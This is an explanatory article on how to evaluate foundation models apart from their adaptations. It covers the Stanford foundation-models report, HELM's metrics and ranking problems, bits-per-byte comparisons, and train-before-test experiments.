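# How to evaluate foundation models themselves, not only their uses

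## What does it mean to evaluate a foundation model itself?

A foundation model is an AI model that has learned from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. An early example is OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the same model could then translate, answer trivia questions and write convincing news articles. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the name in a report by more than 100 people at Stanford University, who wanted a word for something important but unfinished. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang explained in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), a post for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that a foundation needs further building before it is useful and that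 nobody should assume it is sound.

Adaptation is whatever turns a foundation model into something that performs a task. It can be as simple as a prompt, which is a written instruction with perhaps a few examples. It can also mean fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned), or adding tools and filters around the model. A base model is a foundation model after pretraining, the long first stage of training on broad data, but before any post-training, the later training to follow instructions or reason at length.

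*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI further trained a base model with 7 billion parameters in three ways. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version replies briefly and directly. For RL-Zero, the team applied reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, directly to the base model. If the Think version takes a mathematics exam, its score depends on the base model, the reasoning training and the wording of the prompt. The score is a fair measure of Think, but it is hard to say what it reveals about the base model. The Olmo team built a separate collection of tests to guide its decisions while the base model was still in development.

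A foundation model matters because the many products built on it can share its defects. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers had adapted almost all leading language systems from a handful of models.

### Three purposes and no fixed task

Bommasani, Kawin Ethayarajh and Omar Khattab began the Stanford report's section on evaluation with three purposes it serves: tracking progress, understanding what a model does, and documenting it for other people. All three are routine for a system with one job, such as a spam filter, which can be judged by its error rate.

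Each purpose of evaluation is harder to achieve when a model has no fixed task. Tracking progress means comparing models, but a foundation model has to be adapted before it can do a task, and two teams may adapt their models differently. Understanding a model requires some idea in advance of what to look for, but these models acquire skills that nobody planned. Documentation has to inform someone's decision, and the possible decisions vary as much as the possible applications.

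"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" separates two kinds of evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation measures the foundation model's own properties, apart from any particular task. Extrinsic evaluation measures a task-specific system built from the model, so the result depends on both the model and how it was adapted. Nearly all traditional testing in machine learning is extrinsic.

### Why the training objective is not enough

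There is an obvious candidate for an intrinsic measure, which is how well the model does the thing it learned to do. An evaluator can show GPT-3 unfamiliar text and record the probability it gives to each word that actually comes next. The usual summary is perplexity. For a text of N words it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(word | preceding words)), so a model that gave every correct word a probability of one in twenty would have a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. (Bits per byte, a close relative, counts the bits a model needs to encode each byte of the text.)

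Bommasani and colleagues had two complaints about evaluating a language model by how well it predicts words. The first is that the measure lacks generality. BERT, an earlier language model, learned to fill in a missing word using the words on both sides, while GPT-3 uses only the words before it, so their scores measure different things and can't be converted to a common scale. The second is that hardly anyone cares about word prediction for its own sake. The measure is useful only as long as it correlates with things people do care about, such as the quality of the text a model writes.

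In 2020, Brown and colleagues noted that prediction error correlates well with performance on many downstream tasks. The Stanford researchers accepted that this link had held in some contexts, but expected it to break down over more diverse abilities, unfamiliar settings and concerns other than accuracy. They gave no measured case of this failure. The complaint about incompatible objectives is firmer because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

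### Inferring quality from many tasks

If the training objective is not a suitable measure, evaluators can adapt the model to a wide range of tasks, test each adapted version and combine the scores. All the versions share the same underlying model, so their combined performance is evidence about it. An evaluation that combines separate tests in this way is called a meta-benchmark. SuperGLUE, a well-known example at the time, averaged scores over several language-understanding tasks.

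Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged the "established strengths" of meta-benchmarks and kept them as half of their proposal. But they argued that meta-benchmarks are "likely insufficient" to meet all the goals of evaluation, mainly because of adaptation. A score s(m, a, t) depends on the model m, the adaptation a, and the task t. Averaging over many tasks smooths out the oddities of any one task, but every score still depends on a. When one model scores higher than another, the cause may be a better model or a better adaptation.

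GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, changed with the prompt even though the model's parameters stayed the same. Brown and colleagues reported 64.3% accuracy with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt, and 71.2% with several.

The same confusion makes it hard for a developer to tell from a combined score whether better data, a new training objective or a different architecture improved the model. A policymaker may learn little from a SuperGLUE average, or be misled by it, and the average offers weak grounds for predicting how the model will behave on a task outside the benchmark.

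### Measuring properties directly

The complementary approach is to measure particular capabilities or biases as close to the model as possible. An evaluator might check whether a language model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, or study how persuasive its writing is, which bears on its use for disinformation. Such findings show developers specific weaknesses, and non-specialists can understand them. They may also reveal a new model's promise before anyone has worked out how best to adapt it. Even a direct measurement may need some task and some adaptation, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, but the aim is to keep both to a minimum.

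*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* uses in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, as its main example. Given a few English words with their French translations and one more English word, the model supplies the French without any change to its parameters. Nobody had trained GPT-3 specifically to do this, and the paper argues that conventional task tests offered no clear way to discover it. A standard test of the period fine-tuned the model on each task and recorded the score, so it couldn't show that fine-tuning might be unnecessary. People had to interact with the model itself to discover that.

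The example is good, though a little less clear-cut than it sounds, because Brown and colleagues had already seen weak signs of the ability in earlier work. They set out to test whether it would grow with scale, largely using ordinary task datasets. So exploration seems to matter most for noticing that a property exists, and task tests can then measure it quite well.

How to carry out intrinsic evaluation in general was, the Stanford authors wrote, an open question. They offered three suggestions:

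- Borrow methods from the study of people. Psycholinguists have ways to test a person's command of grammar, and psychologists have measures of social bias. Researchers had already adapted some of both for language models.
- Let people interact with the model directly, since a fixed test finds only what its designer thought of.
- Check that the measure is valid. In particular, a good intrinsic measure should have predictive validity, meaning that it predicts related outcomes in later use.

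The last suggestion limits how separate intrinsic and extrinsic evaluation can be, because evaluators have to adapt the model and run extrinsic tests to find out whether an intrinsic score predicts anything.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) pointed out a further difficulty with base models in *Position*. A base model has learned to produce plausible text, which need not be correct. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake. A base model that answers a question wrongly may be imitating such a page, in which case the error is weak evidence about whether it could reason its way to the right answer. This is a serious problem for testing base models with exam questions. It seems less serious for the grammar example, where the test measures something close to plausibility. How to assess a model before post-training is still an open question, and *On Predicting the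 Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes it as a critical research gap.

### Reporting what went into a score

Extrinsic tests remain necessary, but the Stanford report argues that they should be fairer. A score means little unless readers know what resources were used to achieve it. The report builds on *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), in which the cognitive scientist Tal Linzen estimated that BERT had learned from 3.3 billion words and T5, released a year later, from about 130 billion. T5 scored 88.9% on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points above BERT, yet the two differed mainly in scale. A leaderboard that ranks them side by side does not separate the effects of architecture, data and computing power. Linzen wanted standard training corpora so that the rankings could show which models learn efficiently from less text.

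Bommasani and colleagues thought this was right in principle but doubted that it would happen widely, because foundation models are expensive and commercial pressures influence who can spend how much. As a complement, they proposed reporting the resources used for adaptation, which evaluators could do more easily.

Some of these resources are easy to overlook, such as the labelled examples used to choose a prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, examined claims that a model can learn a task from a handful of examples. Researchers often made such claims after trying many prompts on a larger set of labelled examples and keeping the best one, so the result depended on that larger set too. Perez and colleagues tested nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on recalling facts such as a person's birthplace, and used only five labelled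 examples to choose each prompt. On average, the chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best available ones. Models whose prompts were chosen with the larger set often beat bigger models whose prompts were chosen with five examples, so an unreported difference in method can reverse a ranking.

Access to the model is also a resource. Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it, but full fine-tuning requires the ability to compute changes to its parameters, which many companies do not offer. When an evaluation records the resources each adaptation method requires, readers can judge which method uses them best, which intrinsic evaluation cannot show. Their conclusion applies only to the foundation model tested, since a method that suits one model may not suit another.

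### Smaller tests and adjustable rankings

Benchmarks used to need large datasets, mostly to train the system being tested. A foundation model may need only a few examples, or none. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that designers could make each test much smaller and focus on quality and variety, which would also let groups with little money contribute. They asked evaluators to report robustness, fairness, efficiency and environmental impact as well as accuracy, and Stanford researchers took up this call in their 2022 HELM benchmark.

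Using several criteria makes it harder to say which model is best, because people weigh them differently. Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky had already proposed, in *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (2020), that leaderboards publish enough information for each user to re-rank the models. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues built a working version in *Dynaboard* (2021). By default, it gives half the weight to task performance and divides the rest among speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. Users can change the weights to re-rank the models, so an engineer with a small device can favour memory and a hospital can favour robustness. Dynaboard ranked systems for particular tasks, such as detecting hate speech, so it accounted for differences in values but did not separate the effect of the foundation model from the effect of its adaptation.

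### Does risk depend on the use?

Some people who evaluate AI systems doubt that a model, or at least its safety, can be judged apart from its use. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reports on interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, evaluation firms, universities and civil society. Some thought that tests designed without a use in mind made no sense. One recommended the approach of aviation and nuclear energy, where evaluators look for hazards that can arise in a specific application. The institute concluded that foundation model safety "cannot be tested in a vacuum", because it also depends on the users, the interface and the tools the model can access. It still saw value in laboratory tests, as long as evaluators also run tests in context.

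Bommasani and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They wrote that nobody can fully assess a model's harms without knowing how people will deploy it, and that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable with good filters. But they argued that both kinds of evaluation are needed because providers, application developers, auditors and policymakers need different evidence. A company deciding how to train its next model has no application to test, so it has to evaluate the model itself. For a regulator investigating a hiring tool, a general score for the underlying model is a poor substitute for testing the tool.

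One proposal is to give people who work only on the model stand-in measurements that represent a range of likely uses, with documentation like the data sheets that accompany metals and plastics. Engineers can trust a data sheet for steel because well-tested theory connects the strength of a sample to the load a bridge will bear. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, foundation models have no such theory, so a test result doesn't guarantee how a model will behave in real conditions or after someone modifies it. Until such a theory exists, we can only learn whether a measurement of the model applies to its uses by checking it against each set of uses separately.

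## How did HELM put the idea into practice, and what did it find?

In November 2022 some of the same researchers, at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), released HELM, a benchmark meant to check language models against many sets of uses at once. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that their "object of evaluation is the language model, not a scenario-specific system". Most of HELM still consists of tasks, so it mainly follows the 2021 report's approach of combining many task scores, though a smaller part measures particular properties more directly. The models it compared are long out of date, but the difficulties the team had are still instructive.

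### One question from start to finish

A HELM test combines a scenario, a model with some adaptation, and one or more metrics. A scenario represents a use case as a list of inputs with reference answers. One scenario contains anatomy questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. In one question, the model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The reference answer is homeostasis.

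Adaptation turns the question into a prompt. The prompt has a line introducing multiple-choice questions about anatomy, five solved examples, the test question with its options lettered A to D, and finally "Answer:". The team limited the model's output to one token (a word or piece of a word) and always took the most probable one. The correct output for this question is the letter D.

The metrics then turn the model's outputs into numbers. For accuracy, D counts as one and anything else as zero, and the score is the average over all the questions. Calibration compares the model's confidence with its success. If the model gives each of 1,000 answers a probability of 0.7, about 700 should be right. For robustness, the team also asked the question with misspellings and other small changes, and counted the model's worst result. For fairness, they did the same with changes to the dialect or to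 words that indicate race or gender. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 57.1% on the anatomy questions, 55.1% on the robustness measure and 52.4% on the fairness measure.

Liang and colleagues treated every model as a black box that receives text and returns text with probabilities. This let them test commercial models whose inner workings were secret, but they had to leave out properties such as interpretability, which require access to those workings.

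### Three principles

The first principle was to test broadly and state what was left out. Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of available datasets. The HELM team instead began by mapping what people might want to test, using the topic list of a major language-processing conference. They then chose tasks that ordinary users would encounter, such as question answering and summarization. With the map, they could list what was missing, including medical and financial text.

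HELM also applies seven kinds of metric (accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency) to the same scenarios wherever possible, which makes trade-offs between them visible. Previously, researchers had often tested for toxic output on a separate dataset rather than on the tasks people use a model for. In HELM, fairness concerns how accuracy changes between social groups, while bias concerns the text a model writes, such as how often it mentions women and men.

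The last principle was to test models under standard conditions. Before HELM, the original papers on Google's T5 and on a model from Anthropic had no test dataset in common. Even after the team gathered results from later papers, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core scenarios, often under different conditions.

| Part of HELM | Size |
|---|---|
| Models | 30, from 12 organizations |
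| Core scenarios, with all applicable metrics | 16 |
| Targeted scenarios, each for a particular skill or risk | 26 |
| Pairs of core scenario and metric measured | 98 of 112 (87.5%) |
| Average coverage of the core scenarios | 17.9% before, 96.0% after |
| Runs (one model on one scenario) | 4,939 |
| Fees for commercial models | $38,001 |
| Computing time for open models | about 19,500 GPU hours |

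Most of the 14 missing pairs make no sense to measure. For example, a model that answers with a single letter writes no text that could be toxic.

### Measuring efficiency

The team used developers' own figures for the energy used in training where they existed. Otherwise they multiplied the number of GPUs (the chips that do the computing) by their average power in kilowatts and the hours of training, and then by 1.1 for cooling and other overheads. They then estimated emissions by multiplying the result by the carbon intensity of the electricity supply. Some developers, such as AI21 Labs, had published too little for any estimate.

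The speeds of finished models are hard to compare because the time a request takes also depends on the provider's hardware and software and on how many other customers are waiting. Liang and colleagues therefore estimated two runtimes. The denoised runtime reflects the provider's hardware and software but excludes delays from waiting and other fluctuations, so it approximates what a customer can expect when those delays are small. The idealized runtime is an estimate for the same model on standard hardware and software. It comes closer to measuring the model itself, but the team could calculate it only for models whose architecture was public.

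### What a single accuracy score would hide

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall. TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters from Microsoft and NVIDIA, came second. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about books and film scripts, TNLG v2 came third with 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the team counted its worst result across small changes to the text, a weakness that the accuracy ranking alone would not have shown.

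Other metrics exposed different problems. On BBQ, a test of social bias, text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model by a wide margin, at 89.5%. But when a question gave too little information to decide, only it and the next two most accurate models gave answers that leaned towards common social prejudices. Meta's OPT-175B predicted tweets in African American English considerably worse than tweets in White English (2.114 bits per byte against 1.506, where lower is better). More accurate models tended to be better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

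These striking cases were exceptions. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all scenarios, partly because the team measured robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered questions. The extra metrics were therefore more useful for finding particular failures than for changing the overall ranking.

The ranking also mixed models at different stages of development. Text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model had both been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, while most of the others had not. Anthropic's model came third in accuracy with 52 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as TNLG v2. Liang and colleagues took this as evidence that instruction tuning is an efficient way to improve a model. A high place in HELM could therefore reflect good post-training as much as a good base model.

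### The same model at 79% and 30%

The strongest challenge to HELM's standard conditions is its finding that the layout of multiple-choice questions can greatly change a model's score. HellaSwag gives the beginning of a short passage and asks which of four endings fits best. An evaluator can attach each ending separately and see which one the model rates as most probable, or present all four together, as in the anatomy example, and ask for a letter. OPT-175B scored 79.1% with the endings presented separately, which made it one of the most accurate models, but 30.2% with them presented together, barely better than guessing.

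The comparison is imperfect because the joint prompt contained five solved examples and the separate prompts contained none. This difference probably doesn't explain the drop, since adding an example helped the models on nearly all the scenarios where the team varied the number of examples.

All six models in this experiment did best on HellaSwag when the endings were presented separately, so an evaluator could use one method for all of them. On OpenBookQA, the best method varied by model. The table includes a third method, which presents the answers separately and then corrects for how probable each answer is on its own.

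| Layout of OpenBookQA questions | OPT-175B | Anthropic's 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with correction | 58.6% | 55.8% |
| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Together | 30.9% | 69.6% |

With either separate method, the two models look about equally good. With the answers together, Anthropic's model leads by almost 39 points, and if each model gets its best layout, it leads by 11. All of these are reasonable ways to run the test, and the scores don't show which one gives the true difference between the models.

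Prompt wording could matter just as much. One prompt gave Anthropic's model 67.3% on questions from Google searches but cut the score of BLOOM, an open model, from about 60% to 8.5%. The choice of solved examples usually mattered less. The team ran each test with three sets of examples, and for 24 of 28 models the typical gap between the best and worst set was under 3 points. But there were exceptions, such as GPT-3 scoring 37.6% with one set and 63.6% with another on the same search questions.

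A standard prompt gives every model the same test but not an equal chance of doing well. Liang and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that developers declare how others should evaluate their models. But developers could then choose prompting methods that raise their own models' scores. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4, which used an elaborate prompting method for Gemini Ultra and ordinary prompting with five examples for GPT-4. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with the elaborate method and 83.7% with ordinary prompting. A common prompt prevents developers from raising their scores this way, though it may favour some models by accident.

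### How mean win rate works

Liang and colleagues did not combine all their results into one number, and they doubted that any formula could suit everyone. They did compare the models on one metric at a time by counting wins, and later HELM leaderboards used the same idea to produce a ranking. A model's mean win rate is the share of other models it beats on a scenario, averaged over all the scenarios:

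MWR(m) = (1/S) Σ (number of other models that m beats on scenario s) / (M − 1)

Here S is the number of scenarios, M is the number of models, and the sum runs over the scenarios. The method avoids averaging scores that use different scales. But Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *HELM Lite* that a win rate means nothing in isolation, because it depends on which other models are compared.

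A small invented example shows how much this can matter:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Win rate among A, B and C | Win rate among all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| D | 0.796 | 0.30 | – | 0.375 |
| E | 0.794 | 0.31 | – | 0.375 |

With three models, A beats both rivals on test 1 and neither on test 2, so its mean win rate is 0.50. B beats one rival on test 1 and both on test 2, so it leads with 0.75. Now add two more models, D and E. On test 1 they score in the tiny gap between A and B, so A beats all four rivals and B beats only one. On test 2 they score below A, so A beats two of its four rivals and B beats all four. A now leads B by 0.75 to 0.625, although their average scores are still 0.60 and 0.695.

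This happened in HELM itself. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues at IBM Research (2023) found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that the top two models, text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest, swapped places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was in the comparison. They expected such cases to be common. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and a smaller version that is slightly worse at everything gives the larger one extra wins. A developer could even submit weak copies on purpose to push a model up the ranking.

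### Too few scenarios and more than enough questions

Perlitz and colleagues at IBM also tested how much HELM's ranking depended on its designers' choice of scenarios. They drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, then recalculated the ranking, and repeated this 1,000 times. They found that a different choice of scenarios would quite likely have changed the ranking, the scores and the winner. As they acknowledged, this assumes that the 16 scenarios are a sample from a larger pool of equally good ones. That assumption seems fair, since the HELM team chose scenarios partly for practical reasons.

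First place was uncertain even when the scenarios stayed the same. When the IBM team resampled only the questions, neighbouring models near the top swapped places in about 22% of cases. The rate fell to 14% when they counted each dataset separately instead of grouping related datasets into one scenario. They concluded that arguing over which model was best on HELM was pointless.

HELM had more questions than it needed to rank the models, however. A tenth of them produced nearly the same ranking, and one in 400 still sorted the models into roughly the right groups. A full evaluation could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU hours per model, so the IBM team proposed a shorter procedure called Flash-HELM, which first tests a new model on a very small sample. If the model clearly belongs near the bottom, the evaluation stops. Otherwise the sample grows in steps, and only the strongest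 models get the full test. On seven models that the team had not used to design the procedure, Flash-HELM gave ranks close to the originals with up to 200 times less computation.

These results support the 2021 report's advice to make tests smaller and more varied. An evaluator with a fixed budget would do better to add scenarios and prompts than to ask more questions of the same kind.

### Which requests HELM met

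Of the report's recommendations, HELM most fully followed the one to use criteria beyond accuracy. It also partly followed the recommendation to report adaptation fairly. Every model received at most five examples, which stayed the same for all the questions in a run, and the team published every prompt and answer so that others could check them. Readers can decide for themselves how much weight to give each metric, as the report recommended.

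The models still took enormously different resources to build, and the efficiency figures covered only part of that difference. The team often could not tell whether a model had seen the test questions during training. Liang and colleagues used only prompting, even though the report had described adaptation as a broad family of methods. They expected that small models might do better with fine-tuning, and warned against assuming that their findings would hold under other methods. Nearly all the tests were in English. The team relied largely on the datasets' creators for evidence that each dataset measured what it was supposed to.

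HELM made less progress on intrinsic evaluation. Its targeted scenarios include the kind of grammar test that the report had suggested, in which a model should give the acceptable one of two sentences that differ in one word a higher probability. All the models did about equally well overall, so the test did little to show which was better. On irregular word forms, however, some of the models that were best at the core tasks were among the worst, a weakness that the task scores had not revealed. The team also found that how well a model predicts text is a poor guide to its accuracy on tasks when comparing different families of models.

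### Later leaderboards

HELM Lite, released in December 2023, was cheaper and covered only capabilities. It added medicine, law and translation, and dropped the altered questions because simple robustness and fairness scores had closely followed accuracy. It also dropped calibration and text prediction, because developers no longer disclosed the probabilities of many newer commercial models. Developers also withheld the base models of GPT-4 and Claude, which outsiders need to measure a model apart from its adaptation, so the HELM team had to get a chat assistant to complete a pattern of examples. A correct answer in the wrong format could count as an error, and GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 because it followed the instructions less well.

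CRFM later applied the HELM software to many other areas. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, the software's documentation, lists projects on images, audio and medicine. In September, Stanford CRFM (2025) released a long-context leaderboard that ranked models by mean score, which does not change when other models are added. Its ranking was close to that of HELM's general capabilities leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

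An Arabic leaderboard followed in December 2025. In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry gave the models no solved examples because every model had been instruction-tuned. To keep conditions equal, they switched off extended reasoning where they could and excluded models that always used it. They later found a bug that had removed the accompanying passage from some questions, and on June 3, 2026 they published a correction that slightly changed some scores.

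Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on June 1, 2026, CRFM no longer adds new evaluations to HELM's leaderboards. The existing leaderboards remain available, and volunteers maintain the software when they have time.

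## How much of a score belongs to the model rather than to its adaptation?

HELM tested whatever versions developers had released, so its scores couldn't separate the quality of the base model from the effect of post-training. Researchers have since tried to distinguish the two by measuring how well a base model predicts text before adaptation, or by adapting every model in the same way and comparing the results.

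### Comparing predictions in a common unit

Perplexity is hard to compare between models because it is an average over tokens, and each developer decides how its model divides text into tokens. Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total error by the length of the text, which is the same for every model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes DeepMind's Gopher model, defines it as the total log loss in base 2 divided by the number of bytes:

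bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(token | preceding tokens)

Here B is the number of bytes in the text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one byte. Suppose that two models read the same 1,000-byte text:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Average bits per token | 4 | 4.5 |
| Perplexity per token | 16 | 22.6 |
| Total bits | 1,000 | 900 |
| Bits per byte | 1.0 | 0.9 |

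Model B predicts the whole text better, even though its perplexity is worse. It assigns a lower probability to each token on average, but its tokens are longer, so it uses fewer of them to cover the text.

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of books, web pages, code and academic papers, reports 1.23 bits per byte for the smallest GPT-2 model, 1.05 for the largest, and 0.72 for the largest GPT-3 model.

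### Does better prediction lead to better performance?

HELM found a "messy" relationship between prediction and accuracy across model families, but it measured prediction in bits per byte on The Pile, which some of the models had trained on and others had not. Training on a text improves a model's prediction of it without necessarily improving anything else.

In a tidier experiment, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained all their models, which had 14 million to 600 million parameters, on one corpus. Some models saw each document once, some saw it many times, and some also saw paraphrases. They compared the models' validation loss (prediction error on text held back from training) with their performance on tasks such as HellaSwag and reading comprehension. All the runs fell on a single curve, so models that predicted the held-out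 text equally well did about equally well on the tasks, regardless of their size or whether their training text was repeated or paraphrased.

Qin and colleagues did not fine-tune their models. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, did, and the link became less reliable. They varied weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, in models with 0.5 billion to 4 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on twelve tasks covering reasoning, language understanding, common sense and safety. One group of models had a billion parameters each and had trained for an unusually long time:

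| Weight decay | Loss after pretraining (lower is better) | After fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual setting) | 2.6088 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | Noticeably better |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | Noticeably better |

A developer who chose the model with the lowest loss would have picked the wrong one to fine-tune. Han and colleagues attribute this to differences in plasticity, a model's ability to learn from further training, which the loss doesn't measure. They compared at most ten models in each group, and lower loss still tended to go with better results overall, so this is evidence only of exceptions to that trend.

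*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of fine-tuned scores failing to separate models. In federated training, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. The paper compares 26 such models and one trained in the ordinary way, all with 16 million parameters. Their perplexities ranged from 89 to 384, yet after full fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they all scored between 50.0 and 53.1. The model with the best perplexity scored 51.9, and the one with the worst scored 52.5.

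However, the team also fine-tuned five models of the same size with random parameters and no pretraining, which scored between 50.9 and 52.6. Pretraining had apparently given the pretrained models, which were tiny, almost no advantage on GLUE after fine-tuning. The experiment is a warning that fine-tuning can hide differences between base models, but it is weak evidence about whether loss predicts the performance of larger ones. Großer and colleagues recommended tests closer to the training objective, because predicting the GLUE texts preserved the models' original order well (a rank correlation of 0.93). This is unsurprising, since predicting those texts uses the same skill as pretraining.

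The three designs differ enough that their results can all be right. Loss worked well when Qin and colleagues changed the training data and tested the models directly, but less well when Han and colleagues changed something that affects later learning.

Post-training can matter much more than any of these differences. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on AI progress. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own curve. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but pointed out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary of his article,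 oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length. They have almost the same loss as GPT-4o but score 15.5 and 22 points higher on the index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similar losses don't prove that models share a base model, but the most likely explanation is that post-training produced most of these gains. Loss also can't rank models from different companies here, because each company calculates it with its own code.

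### Testing a model that is still in development

Developers have to choose between base models long before post-training, often by comparing small trial versions. A small model may get almost every hard question wrong, in which case accuracy doesn't help them choose. Qin and colleagues had this problem with mathematics, trivia and programming tests, so they replaced accuracy with the number of bits per byte the model needed to encode the correct answer after reading the question.

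If a change in the training data raises the probability of a correct answer from 1% to 10%, but a wrong answer remains more likely, accuracy stays at zero. The number of bits needed to encode the correct answer, however, falls from 6.6 to 3.3. A developer who measures this can see an improvement well before the model starts to answer correctly.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used prediction-based measures like this for small models in OlmoBaseEval, the collection of tests that guided its work on the Olmo 3 base models. Ai2 also looked for noisy tests, whose scores vary for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. It enlarged some of them and removed others, so that a difference in scores was more likely to reflect a real difference between models.

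Ai2 has since released *olmo-eval* (2026), software for repeating such tests throughout development. It separates a task, which consists of the questions and the scoring rule, from the harness, which controls how the model runs and which tools it can use. A developer can, for example, give a model the same questions with and without a search tool and attribute the difference in scores to the tool. This lets an evaluator change one part of the adaptation at a time, though it doesn't isolate the base model.

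The software reports a standard error for each score and the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably distinguish from noise. It can also compare two versions of a model question by question, which is more informative than comparing their averages. Suppose an old version answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and a new one answers 620. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the 2-point gain could easily be chance. But if the versions disagree on only 60 questions, and the new one is right on 40 of them, the standard error is about 0.8 points and the gain is probably real.

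### Giving every model the same preparation

Finished models are harder to compare because some have been trained for the test. A model trained on many similar multiple-choice questions will learn how to handle them, even if its training data includes none of the actual test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) called this "training on the test task" and argued that it could explain why some model families seem better than others. They proposed giving every model the same task-specific training before evaluation, because developers rarely reveal enough about their data to correct for the differences.

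Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, they:

1. fine-tuned every model on the benchmark's own training questions, going through them five times at each of three learning rates;
2. kept the version of each model that did best on a separate validation set;
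3. scored that version on the test questions and ranked the models.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The researchers then used Kendall's τ to check whether different benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models that two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

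Without the extra training, the average τ between benchmarks was 0.52, so two benchmarks ranked roughly 76% of pairs of models in the same order. With it, τ rose to 0.76, or agreement on about 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even for the two mathematics benchmarks, τ was only 0.55 without the training and rose to 0.84 with it. Much of the apparent variety in what models are good at therefore seems to come from uneven preparation.

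The study also helps explain HELM's messy result. Zhang and colleagues measured bits per byte on text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. This removed the problem with The Pile, yet the average τ between prediction and benchmark rankings was still only 0.48. It rose to 0.74 after every model had received the same training. Prediction before fine-tuning agreed well with benchmark performance afterwards for base models (0.78), but much less well for instruction-tuned models (0.51).

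This is the best evidence so far that a measurement of the base model alone can be informative about its later uses. It is compatible with the exceptions Han and colleagues found, because Zhang and colleagues compared models ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A measure can correctly rank models that differ this much but fail to rank two that are nearly identical.

The choice of benchmarks may make the method look somewhat better than it is. Zhang and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice tests and excluded six benchmarks with odd fine-tuning results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Train-before-test also requires training questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and permission to fine-tune, which some commercial providers don't readily give.

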